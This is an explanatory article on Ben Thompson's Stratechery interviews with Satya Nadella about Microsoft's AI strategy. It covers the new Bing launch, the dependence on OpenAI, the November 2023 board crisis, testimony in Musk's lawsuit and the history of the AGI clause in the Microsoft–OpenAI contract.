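# Ben Thompson's Stratechery interviews with Satya Nadella on Microsoft's AI strategy

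## The interviews, the people and the Bing launch

Ben Thompson writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter about the business strategy of technology and media companies. Since 2019 he has interviewed Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, five times. Two of those interviews, in May 2024 and June 2026, deal largely with artificial intelligence, covering Microsoft's reliance on the AI company OpenAI, the AI assistants it sells, and its spending on data centres. Thompson also held a related conversation without Nadella in February 2023, on the day Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. He spoke to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

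### The people

According to *About*, his page on Stratechery's site, Thompson interned at Apple and later worked at Microsoft, on Windows, and at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. He started Stratechery in 2013 and has made his living from it since 2014. One article a week is free, and subscribers get three more updates. A subscription cost $12 a month or $120 a year in 2021, according to Fortune's *Ben Thompson / Stratechery*. Thompson says he owns no individual shares in the companies he covers, takes no consulting or speaking work from them and pays for his own travel to their events.

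Thompson is not a neutral observer of Nadella, though. In their June 2026 conversation, published on Stratechery as *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he praised Nadella for ending Windows' hold over the company and joked that he had reached the "butter-up portion of the interview". He also asked whether Microsoft had underinvested in AI and become complacent because of its partnership with OpenAI.

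Nadella joined Microsoft from Sun Microsystems in the early 1990s and became its third chief executive on 4 February 2014, after Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, according to a GeekWire interview with him. Scott worked on the machine learning behind Google's advertising auction before the company went public in 2004, and later ran engineering and operations at LinkedIn. He already knew Altman, who had once tried to hire him for a start-up called Loopt. In 2023 Altman gave Scott personally 75 to 80 per cent of the credit for the partnership between their companies, which Scott thought too generous.

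### The conversations

| Date | Guests | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Nadella | Build, Microsoft's yearly conference for developers |
| April 2020 | Nadella and Adam Silver, commissioner of the NBA | A partnership between Microsoft and the basketball league |
| October 2022 | Nadella and Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | A partnership between the two companies on virtual reality |
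| 7 February 2023 | Scott and Altman | Launch of the new Bing |
| 20 May 2024 | Nadella | Launch of the Copilot+ PC, a class of Windows computers with a chip for AI |
| 21 May 2024 | Scott | Build |
| June 2026 | Nadella | Build |

Thompson interviewed Nadella only once from 2023 through 2025, in May 2024. He therefore did not question Nadella in the months after ChatGPT appeared or during OpenAI's November 2023 crisis, and much of what people quote from Nadella on those subjects comes from interviews with other people.

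According to Thompson's 2024 introduction in Stratechery, he met Nadella minutes after the Copilot+ PC event and the day before the Build keynote. In June 2026 he remembered the meeting as having come after Build. The first third of the Nadella interview is about laptops because it came so soon after the Copilot+ PC event. Thompson met Scott the next day, after the keynote, and published both interviews together.

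Thompson publishes the conversations as podcasts and as transcripts "lightly edited for clarity". Time is short. He told Scott and Altman that he would have to skip his usual questions about a guest's life, and he closed the 2024 interview with a remark about limited time. He asks a business analyst's questions about who depends on whom, where the profit will end up and what a rival can copy. He often offers his own theory and asks the guest to react, so some of the best-known lines in the transcripts are Thompson's, including "He who owns compute runs the world?", to which Nadella only answered "Right". He often asks follow-up questions, but he has no documents to confront his guests with, and each of these conversations took place within hours of a product launch that the guest had come to promote. Once, in 2026, he added an editor's note because Microsoft's documentation did not match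 what Nadella had told him about a product.

### Terms, and the partnership in outline

The speakers in these interviews assume their audience knows certain terms. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions or write code. After training a model, a company runs it to answer requests, a stage engineers call inference. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time. Azure is Microsoft's business renting out computing power from very large data centres. Companies in this business, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Capital expenditure, or capex, here means mostly spending on data centres and chips. Copilot is Microsoft's brand for AI assistants, including GitHub Copilot for programmers and Microsoft 365 Copilot for office work. Thompson also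 uses the business strategy distinction between vertical integration and a modular approach. In vertical integration, one company builds every layer, from chips to models to applications. In a modular approach, different companies supply the layers, and a customer can swap one supplier's part for another's.

The partnership began when Nadella and Altman talked for a few minutes at a conference in the summer of 2018, after which Nadella put Scott in charge of the talks. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more in 2021, and a further multibillion-dollar sum in January 2023. By May 2024 it had invested more than $13 billion in total, according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella is facing the AI arms race with urgency* (Brady and Gordon, 2024). Microsoft gave OpenAI money and the computing it needed to train its models. In return, Microsoft received an IP licence, which gave it the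 contractual right to use OpenAI's models, code and methods, and it built products on them. The investment did not give Microsoft control, because a nonprofit's board governed OpenAI, including the commercial subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested. Until April 2026 Microsoft's rights also depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Thompson wrote in 2023 that he could remember almost no similar arrangement in the technology industry.

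### The new Bing

Microsoft presented the new Bing at its Redmond headquarters on 7 February 2023, a little over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Thompson described the product and the event in the Stratechery post *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. Users could type a question and get a prose answer, either beside the usual list of links or in a separate chat window. An OpenAI model wrote the answers, drawing on general knowledge that ended in 2021 and on current pages from Bing's ordinary search, which the answers linked to. When asked about LeBron James, the new Bing correctly reported that he had broken the NBA scoring record the night before, but it also made up a paragraph and attributed it to Thompson. Microsoft would not name the model. When Thompson asked Altman whether it was GPT-4, Altman called model numbers "a dumb framework". Microsoft confirmed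 five weeks later that the model was GPT-4.

Nadella told the audience that a race in search was starting that day. He explained the economics to Joanna Stern, then a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, and Thompson quoted his explanation in his post. Nadella told her that search was the most profitable category on earth, "so all I need is a few more users", while his competitor had to keep all of its users and gross margin.

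The positions differ because Bing had far more room to gain searches. In 2023 it had about 3 per cent of searches worldwide and Google had about 92 per cent. One percentage point moving from Google to Bing would raise Bing's volume by a third and lower Google's by about 1 per cent. If chat cut the revenue from each search by a fifth, a search engine would need a quarter more searches to earn the same amount. Bing could get them by growing from 3 to 3.75 per cent of the market, but Google would need 115 per cent. This calculation leaves out the higher cost of answering by chat and assumes a fixed number of searches worldwide. If chat leads people to search more, Google could make up lost revenue from the extra searches.

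Thompson considered the case where chat cuts search revenue. Advertisers bid at auction to appear beside the results for a query, and they pay when a user chooses their link. A chat answer leaves the user much less to choose from. Thompson had noticed that the new Bing kept the old page with advertisements, but that almost every demonstration went straight to the chat window. He asked Scott whether such models might turn out to be "value-destructive", which would be fine for a company with 4 per cent of the market but less so for a dominant one.

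Altman asked to go first because, he said, Scott would be too polite. He said he would not feel great if he were sitting on "a lethargic search monopoly" and had to think about new kinds of advertisement and perhaps a temporary fall in earnings. Scott said a gain in share would be "just great for Microsoft", even if advertising in chat never earned as much as it does in normal search. As a former Google employee, he had seen the search business change a good deal over twenty years, and he expected Microsoft to work out the advertising formats and the business model eventually.

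Scott was more definite about costs. Altman had written that a ChatGPT conversation cost OpenAI pennies, which is very high for an internet service, and Thompson had watched Bing spend several minutes on a single request for code that morning. Scott replied that Microsoft had spent heavily on making the models cheaper to run, and that Bing's costs already looked favourable, which allowed the company to offer it free with advertising.

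Neither Nadella nor Altman explained how an advertisement would work inside a chat answer. Altman found it "inconceivable" that they could not make money from something so useful, but when Thompson asked again whether the old format made sense with chat, Altman said he did not know and nobody else did either. That left Nadella's argument about asymmetry, which held only if Bing gained users.

### What happened to Bing and Google

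Bing has gained users, slowly. The marketing agency MPG ONE, in *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)*, averaged the monthly figures of StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic:

| Year | Bing, worldwide | Google, worldwide | Bing, US | Google, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.20% | 92.08% | 6.91% | 87.21% |
| 2023 | 2.98% | 92.36% | 6.64% | 88.57% |
| 2024 | 3.75% | 90.65% | 7.38% | 87.72% |
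| 2025 | 4.03% | 89.92% | 7.98% | 86.10% |
| January to September 2026 | 4.85% | 90.42% | 9.53% | 85.39% |

Bing's share fell in the year of the launch but has risen every year since. Its best month worldwide in StatCounter's records was September 2026, at 5.29 per cent. Google's losses are small and uneven. Its share was 89.94 per cent that month and back at 91.05 per cent in October, according to the StatCounter figure in Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026).

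It is hard to tell how much of Bing's gain is due to AI. Windows computers come with Bing as the default, and desktop computers' share of web traffic rose from 37 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent in 2026, which would help Bing whatever the quality of its answers. But Bing also grew between 2023 and 2024, when the desktop share was falling, so this cannot be the whole explanation. StatCounter counts visits that search engines send to other websites, so the table excludes questions put to ChatGPT and other chatbots. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, by OpenAI's count, and much of the new competition that Nadella promised Google has come from OpenAI, Microsoft's partner.

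Microsoft's search revenue is less encouraging than its market share. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Ads Revenue Up 12%*, lists the yearly growth of its search and advertising revenue over six quarters, ending with July to September 2026: 21, 16, 10, 12, 10 and 12 per cent. These figures exclude traffic acquisition costs, the payments to partners who send searches to Bing. Before that deduction, the latest quarter's revenue rose 10 per cent to $6.55 billion. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Microsoft's search and ad sales, now with LinkedIn, gain 10% to $6.6bn*, this revenue now includes advertising on LinkedIn. Outsiders can therefore no longer see what Bing earns by itself.

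In the same three months Google's revenue from search and related services grew faster, by 12 per cent, to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The figure for the third quarter two years earlier was $49.4 billion, according to Axios' *Amid AI spending surge, Alphabet delivers on core products* (2024). Revenue therefore rose 28 per cent while Google added AI summaries, and then a full chat mode called AI Mode, to its own search engine. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, said that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. Google could therefore grow in a way that a fixed market would not have allowed.

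Thompson's question has nevertheless come up again, this time at Google. Growth in search revenue slowed from 17 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the figure Pichai (2026) gave investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, to 12 per cent in the third. This was the second slowdown in a row, and one reason Google gave was that AI Mode earns less than traditional search, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. Clicks on advertisements rose by 8 per cent in the third quarter and the price per click by 4 per cent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

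Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6 per cent on 29 October, cutting its market value by nearly $500 billion. *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) links the fall to the weak earnings of AI Mode. Investors also had other reasons to sell, as total revenue was slightly below forecasts, Alphabet had lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in other companies, and it repeated that capital expenditure would rise significantly in 2027.

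## How Nadella explained Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

The new Bing ran on a model that Microsoft had not built. In the launch-day conversation on Stratechery, Thompson asked Scott whether Microsoft was "completely dependent on a separate company" for what was arguably its most important technology. Scott replied that Microsoft still did plenty of its own AI research, but he saw little benefit in spreading scarce researchers, expensive computing and training data across many competing projects. Microsoft had therefore stopped some internal work and accelerated other work, some of which built on OpenAI's technology. This is a good argument for making one large bet, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft should bet on a company it did not control instead of on its own team.

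Altman talked about the risk more openly. He called the two companies' dependence on each other "a little bit scary" and said that "no contract in the world can protect you" from it. He had made the deal because he trusted Scott and Nadella, and he believed that people, rather than companies, make such deals work. He said the two sides would eventually sort out their disagreements if they trusted each other.

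Scott explained more in May 2024, in the second half of Stratechery's *An Interview with Satya Nadella About Aligning Microsoft and AI*. He said Microsoft knew in 2017 that it was behind in AI. By 2019 it had two or three options, and he and Nadella judged that OpenAI was the fastest.

Court documents support Scott's account. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and Microsoft was a co-defendant. According to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from the case, Microsoft's cloud executives turned down a very large request for computing from OpenAI in 2017 because of the cost. In early 2018, Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. In 2019, he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's and "got very,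 very worried". Bill Gates still wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself, but Nadella and Scott chose OpenAI because they found its work on large language models more promising than the alternatives.

The files also show that Microsoft had more than trust and its IP licence to rely on. The 2019 agreement gave OpenAI's investors a vote on major decisions, such as a merger, a dissolution or a change in the company's structure. Votes were weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of the total, so it could block any of these decisions. It had no such power over the nonprofit's board, which could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive without asking Microsoft.

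### The weekend of November 2023

OpenAI's board removed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, later testified about a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day.

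Nadella publicly backed Murati, the interim chief executive, while preparing to hire the people who were leaving. By Saturday evening Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they would have given up. On Sunday night, after the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. Microsoft (2023) published his statements from those days on a page it kept updating.

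Thompson published *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* on Stratechery within hours of that announcement. In it he admitted that his analysis of the OpenAI partnership "was lacking". Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into a range of products and designed data centres and a chip around them, even though OpenAI had no duty to make money. In its operating agreement, OpenAI's commercial subsidiary put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit and warned investors that it might never make any. Thompson thought the directors were doing their job if they believed Altman was working against that mission. He thought his own mistake was to have worried about the philosophy of this arrangement and overlooked how unstable it made OpenAI as a business partner.

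He nevertheless concluded that Microsoft had won. It already had a licence to OpenAI's code and models, short of AGI, and would now get many of OpenAI's staff too, so one could argue that it had "just acquired OpenAI for $0". He wrote that corporate customers no longer had to worry about the dependency because Microsoft "now owns the full stack". The same day, Semafor's *How Satya Nadella won* (2023) came to the same conclusion about the price.

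The arrangement ended a day later, when OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board. The staff stayed at OpenAI. Thompson's price was also wrong by $25 billion, although he couldn't have known that. In his deposition, Nadella called the hiring "definitely not my preferred thing" and said that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave for Microsoft's competitors.

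The offer helped bring Altman back. Hundreds of employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and Toner testified that the offer made their threats much more credible and "changed the calculus" for the board, according to California Insider. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and then supported his return. He told the court he feared the turmoil would destroy the company (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Thompson had argued that the directors had no leverage because OpenAI needed Microsoft's computing and money, which proved more accurate than what he wrote about the acquisition.

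### "Below them, above them, around them"

Nadella gave his fullest account of the dependency that Monday, between the job offer and Altman's return, on the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023). He told Swisher, a journalist, that no customer should worry if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, because Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, the computing and the data. "We are below them, above them, around them," he said. He also said Microsoft was "not single-threaded". Programmers call software single-threaded if it can do only one thing at a time.

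Nadella's claim that Microsoft could carry on "without a blip" is hard to reconcile with his plan to spend $25 billion on OpenAI's staff. The licence let Microsoft keep running and developing the existing models, but the next generation depended on the researchers, and Nadella conceded to Swisher that losing them was a risk. He was also speaking to customers who had just watched Microsoft's main AI supplier come close to collapse, so he had good reason to sound confident.

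Nadella also said that Microsoft would never let such a surprise happen again and would make sure OpenAI fixed its governance. Microsoft did not get a board seat as a result. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, cited reports that the enlarged board would have no place for Microsoft. By July 2024, Microsoft was not going to observe the board's meetings either, according to the headline of Meyer (2024), *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*.

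### The comparison with Intel and SAP

Six months after the crisis, Thompson asked Nadella how conversations with large customers were going. Thompson imagined a customer worrying that Microsoft depended on something it did not control, and that the customer therefore had no control over it either. Neither man mentioned Altman's dismissal.

Nadella put OpenAI "at the same class" as Intel and SAP, two older partners. Intel made the processors for most Windows computers, and SAP, a German maker of business software, worked with Microsoft when Microsoft was building its SQL Server database. He called Microsoft's 2019 decision to give OpenAI a lot of computing power an "unconventional bet", because OpenAI believed in the value of computing more strongly than anyone else, including people inside Microsoft. He said a partnership is hardest to hold together once both sides succeed, and that long-term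 stability comes from "both sides winning on a continuous basis". Under the division of labour he described, Microsoft provides the infrastructure and OpenAI builds the models, while "they build apps, we build apps, third parties build apps". He argued that a company that makes every layer itself does well until one layer stops being competitive, and offered Microsoft's own history as proof.

Thompson had asked what customers were saying and who was in control. Nadella didn't describe any conversations with customers or mention the licence rights he had stressed to Swisher. He explained why both companies would want the partnership to continue, but not what Microsoft could do if OpenAI's directors wanted something else. Thompson then asked about an alliance against Google.

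Thompson was more direct with Scott the next day. He said Microsoft was putting a great deal "in the hands of an entity you don't control" and asked how stressful November 2023 had been. "It was stressful," Scott answered. Like Nadella, he then pointed out that Microsoft had made the PC together with Intel, graphics-chip makers and computer manufacturers. He said systems on this scale are too hard for one company to build alone.

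The Intel comparison works in several ways. Microsoft and Intel were separate companies, and neither could have sold much without the other. Better processors made Windows more useful, and Windows gave people a reason to buy better processors. In the same interview, Scott agreed with Thompson that a large AI model resembles a general-purpose processor, since many kinds of software can be built on it. Microsoft was in one respect safer with OpenAI than it had been with Intel, because it could use OpenAI's code and methods, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and data centres.

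Unlike Intel, which did not sell office software, OpenAI sells ChatGPT to the same companies and employees to whom Microsoft sells Copilot. It also sells developers direct access to the models that they can rent through Azure. Nadella acknowledged that both companies build apps, but he did not address how this affects the comparison with Intel. Because OpenAI is a rival as well as a supplier, its success can come at Microsoft's expense.

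SAP fits this side of the relationship better, since Microsoft went on to sell its own competing business software. But SAP's programs ran on top of Microsoft's database, while Intel's product lay underneath Microsoft's. OpenAI is in both positions, because its models sit underneath Copilot and its own products run on Azure. Neither Intel nor SAP had as much influence over Microsoft's business as OpenAI has.

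The comparison is weakest on governance. Nadella's idea of stability depends on both sides wanting to win and meaning roughly the same thing by winning. Intel and SAP had boards that answered to shareholders, and such boards rarely put a fast-growing business at risk on principle, whereas OpenAI's directors answered to a charitable mission. They dismissed Altman when ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users and both companies were winning commercially. Nadella's answer did not account for people who defined winning differently, even though they had posed the greatest threat to the partnership so far.

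### What Nadella said in court

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella emailed colleagues that he did not want OpenAI to do to Microsoft what Microsoft had done to IBM. IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company. Microsoft kept the right to sell the system to other manufacturers, and when they soon made compatible computers, it earned money from those too. Musk's lawyer presented the email when Nadella testified on 11 May 2026, according to GeekWire.

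The story Nadella told Thompson about Intel is one in which both partners prosper. Two years earlier, he had been thinking about a story in which the large company loses its market to its supplier. His email is strong evidence of what worried him, because he wrote it to colleagues before the lawsuit.

His testimony was also blunter than his interviews. Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had to take scarce computing away from its own AI teams. He called the investment a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was handing much of the development of its core technology to OpenAI and "taking a massive dependency" on it. Scott had presented these facts to Thompson in 2023 as an efficient use of resources. Nadella said he had wanted access to everything the partnership produced, and had wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge.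 One way to do this was to place Microsoft engineers inside OpenAI. The contracts allowed 20 of them full-time, and in future will allow one for every ten OpenAI employees.

Nadella had a reason to stress the danger in court. Musk's side pointed to a January 2023 memo in which Smith told Microsoft's board to expect a return of $92 billion, about seven times its total investment. Nadella replied that the return could just as easily have been zero. The riskier the investment looked, the easier it was to defend such a return. The IBM email doesn't have this weakness, though Musk's lawyers chose their exhibits to support his case.

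Musk argued that Microsoft had used its position to profit from a charity. His lawyers relied partly on text messages from 21 November 2023, in which Altman asked Microsoft's executives about candidates for OpenAI's new board. GeekWire published the names after the court lifted the redactions. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Scott's verdict on Greene was "strong strong no". Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had led the Gates Foundation and who joined the board the following year. The day before these messages, Nadella had told Swisher that the old board's fate was not his decision and that he had no opinion to express on it.

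In court Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore him. He said he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. The messages give some support to both sides. Neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board, but Smith called the economist Larry Summers "too risky", and Altman accepted Summers anyway after asking whether Microsoft could live with it. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggestions had a background in AI safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". In language unlike any he had used with Thompson, he called the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", and he said nobody had ever given him a specific reason for the dismissal.

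Musk's lawyer also cited Nadella's phrase "below them, above them, around them" as a sign of control. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reported Nadella's reply that he had meant the technology and had wanted to reassure people that it would survive if OpenAI did not. The podcast transcript supports him, because his next sentence to Swisher listed software optimisation, tools and infrastructure.

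A lawyer for Microsoft asked Nadella whether Musk had contacted him to object when Microsoft invested in 2019, when it took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020, or when it invested again in 2023. Nadella said no each time. But Musk had objected in public, writing on Twitter in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. According to notes from a Microsoft meeting the next month, Nadella said the company should give some thought to Musk's view.

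On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable duties. Musk said he would appeal.

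### Nadella's answers in June 2026

Thompson interviewed Nadella again a few weeks after the verdict, reminded him of the Intel comparison, and asked how he thought about the partnership now. Neither mentioned the trial or the IBM email, although the email was obviously relevant to the Intel comparison.

Nadella said he was proud of what the two companies had done. He retold the SAP story, but now added that after SAP and Microsoft had both succeeded, "we also then went on to do other things". He still called OpenAI a "premier partner". He said that until 2032 each company would be a customer of the other and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's technology, so "every day OpenAI does well, Microsoft does well". When Thompson joked about a fight between Nadella the operator and Nadella the investor, Nadella answered that Microsoft was an operating company and the investment was "more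 of an accident".

Three negotiated investments and a $92 billion forecast are hard to call an accident, but there is some truth in Nadella's answer. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure's revenue rather than Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits.

Thompson then asked whether Microsoft had been "a little bit lulled to sleep" by handing too much of the work to OpenAI. Nadella said Microsoft now faced much more competition, including from companies whose names he would not have known in 2018. He did not say whether Microsoft had handed over too much, although by then it was training its own models and offering customers models from several other companies.

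Nadella was most specific about OpenAI as a customer. He said a cloud business needs many small customers as well as a few big ones, and that Microsoft's could not consist of "one model company". He expected OpenAI to eventually build its own data centres, and had decided not to give Microsoft's computing capacity "only to one player".

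## AGI in the contract and in Nadella's remarks

Nadella expects Microsoft to keep its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. For years, Microsoft stood to lose some or all of those rights if OpenAI reached AGI. This condition dates to Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected this announcement and the statements that followed over the next seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

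The exception suited OpenAI's mission. OpenAI promised in its charter that AGI would benefit all of humanity, which would have been hard to guarantee if one company already had the rights to it. Microsoft could sell what OpenAI made before reaching AGI, and the nonprofit would decide what to do with AGI itself.

### How the clause worked

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). That decision would have ended at least some of Microsoft's rights, but accounts differ on how many. Willison writes that its commercial rights would have been void. Thompson, in his Stratechery article on the November 2023 crisis, described a perpetual licence to everything "short of artificial general intelligence", which suggests that Microsoft would have kept the older models. Even if it had kept them, its products would have run on ageing models while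 OpenAI offered newer ones to its competitors.

Much therefore depended on how the contract defined AGI. The 36-page 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, according to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. Its definition is almost word for word the charter's, with the same test of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work".

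This definition works as a statement of ambition but is hard to apply. It leaves open whether to count work by jobs, hours or wages, whether physical work counts, and whether a system that beats humans only at great expense has outperformed them. A board that left out physical work might declare AGI years before a board that included it. OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI, since that would free its best technology from Microsoft's licence. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early, and OpenAI could use that worry in negotiations even if it never declared AGI.

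The companies added a second test when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. They called it "Sufficient AGI", according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. OpenAI's board could invoke it after judging the company's AI capable of earning the maximum profits investors were entitled to. The AI did not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the calculation method. The Information, whose December 2024 report Willison quotes, put the total for OpenAI's earliest investors at about $100 billion. Microsoft's part was the $92 billion in Smith's memo to its board.

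This is an odd definition of intelligence. Google's search business would have passed the test long ago, and a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away might never pass it. The definition makes more sense as the point where OpenAI's obligation to its investors ends. OpenAI's commercial subsidiary capped what investors could earn, and profits above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Once OpenAI could pay its investors in full, it had less reason to keep sharing its technology with them.

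Microsoft's $92 billion cap was due to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2025, on top of adjustments for inflation, according to California Insider. Four such increases would have raised it to about $191 billion, doubling the bar for "Sufficient AGI" in four years for purely financial reasons.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

On 28 October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement under which OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for not naming the experts or publishing their criteria. In a joint interview on the BG2 podcast that autumn, Altman and Nadella did not agree on a definition of AGI or a timeline for it.

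The agreement helped more by making less depend on AGI. Microsoft secured access to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. These methods did not include the models' architecture, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code for running them. Microsoft would still have lost its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue if the panel had verified a declaration of AGI.

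The 2025 announcement also said that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", alone or with other companies. This seems to conflict with a footnote in Thompson's November 2023 article. He wrote that the original agreement had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own with OpenAI's technology, but that he understood the latest agreement at the time had already removed the bar. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. In *Satya Nadella*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella credited the new agreement with letting Microsoft be "very, very clear" that it was building a superintelligence team.

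Thompson may have been right that one restriction had gone, but a wider one was evidently still in force. This also weakens the article's main argument, that Microsoft would end up better off by hiring OpenAI's staff, because Altman's team might have moved to a company whose contract prevented it from building AGI, their main goal.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that does not mention AGI. Willison inferred that the AGI clause had ended from the wording that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Verge came to the same conclusion.

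| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032 | Until 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | Ended |
| Azure as the only cloud for OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use its models | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |

Microsoft gave up exclusive rights that a declaration of AGI could have ended at any time. In return, it got payments with a fixed end date and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The companies never publicly agreed on a definition of AGI, and after April their contract no longer required them to.

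### What Thompson asked

Thompson came closest to the subject in the February 2023 conversation on Stratechery. He suggested to Altman that OpenAI was giving away incremental gains in exchange for the resources to reach AGI, and then asked, "how exactly do you define AGI?" Altman objected to the words "giving away". He said that work on AGI was going well and that Microsoft also cared about it a lot, but he didn't define it, and Thompson turned to Scott. OpenAI and Microsoft had just signed their 2023 agreement. If the reports about "Sufficient AGI" are right, Altman had recently accepted a definition that included a dollar figure.

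Thompson did not ask Nadella about the clause in either interview. In May 2024 OpenAI could still have used it to end Microsoft's rights, and by June 2026 the companies had recently dropped it. Thompson came closest in the 2026 interview, when he remarked that "the clock is ticking" on Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. Nadella replied that Microsoft had five years of access left.

Thompson's views may have influenced his choice of questions. He wrote in November 2023 that he had taken a position "in opposition to AI doomers and the call for regulation". Doomers are people who think AI may well cause a catastrophe, so his position would explain why he doesn't ask his guests about catastrophes. It doesn't explain why he didn't ask about the clause, because the clause was a commercial term that decided who could use the technology, and he usually asks about such terms.

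Nadella brought up safety unprompted in May 2024, when Thompson asked whether people still overestimate what happens in two years and underestimate what happens in ten, as Bill Gates once said. Nadella cited a chart from the research group Epoch AI and said that the computing used in machine learning was now doubling perhaps every six months. He said new abilities could emerge at that pace, which made AI safety "a super important thing".

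Earlier in the interview, Nadella had said that the latest models need classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests and answers. Like antivirus software, he said, classifiers need regular updates, and because they must learn from attacks made within the last hour, they have to run in the cloud. This is a sensible way to deal with people who attack or misuse a model, and it also suits Microsoft, which sells cloud services. It helps less when a model misbehaves on its own.

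### Growth as a test of AGI

Nadella's best-known remarks on AGI come from Patel's earlier interview, *Satya Nadella*, published in February 2025. Patel asked what Microsoft would do with so much machine intelligence if its AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, grew tenfold in four years. Nadella said economic growth had to come first. He called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for technology companies to announce they had reached AGI. "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," he said. He also mentioned 7 per cent and, for developed countries, 5 per cent after inflation.

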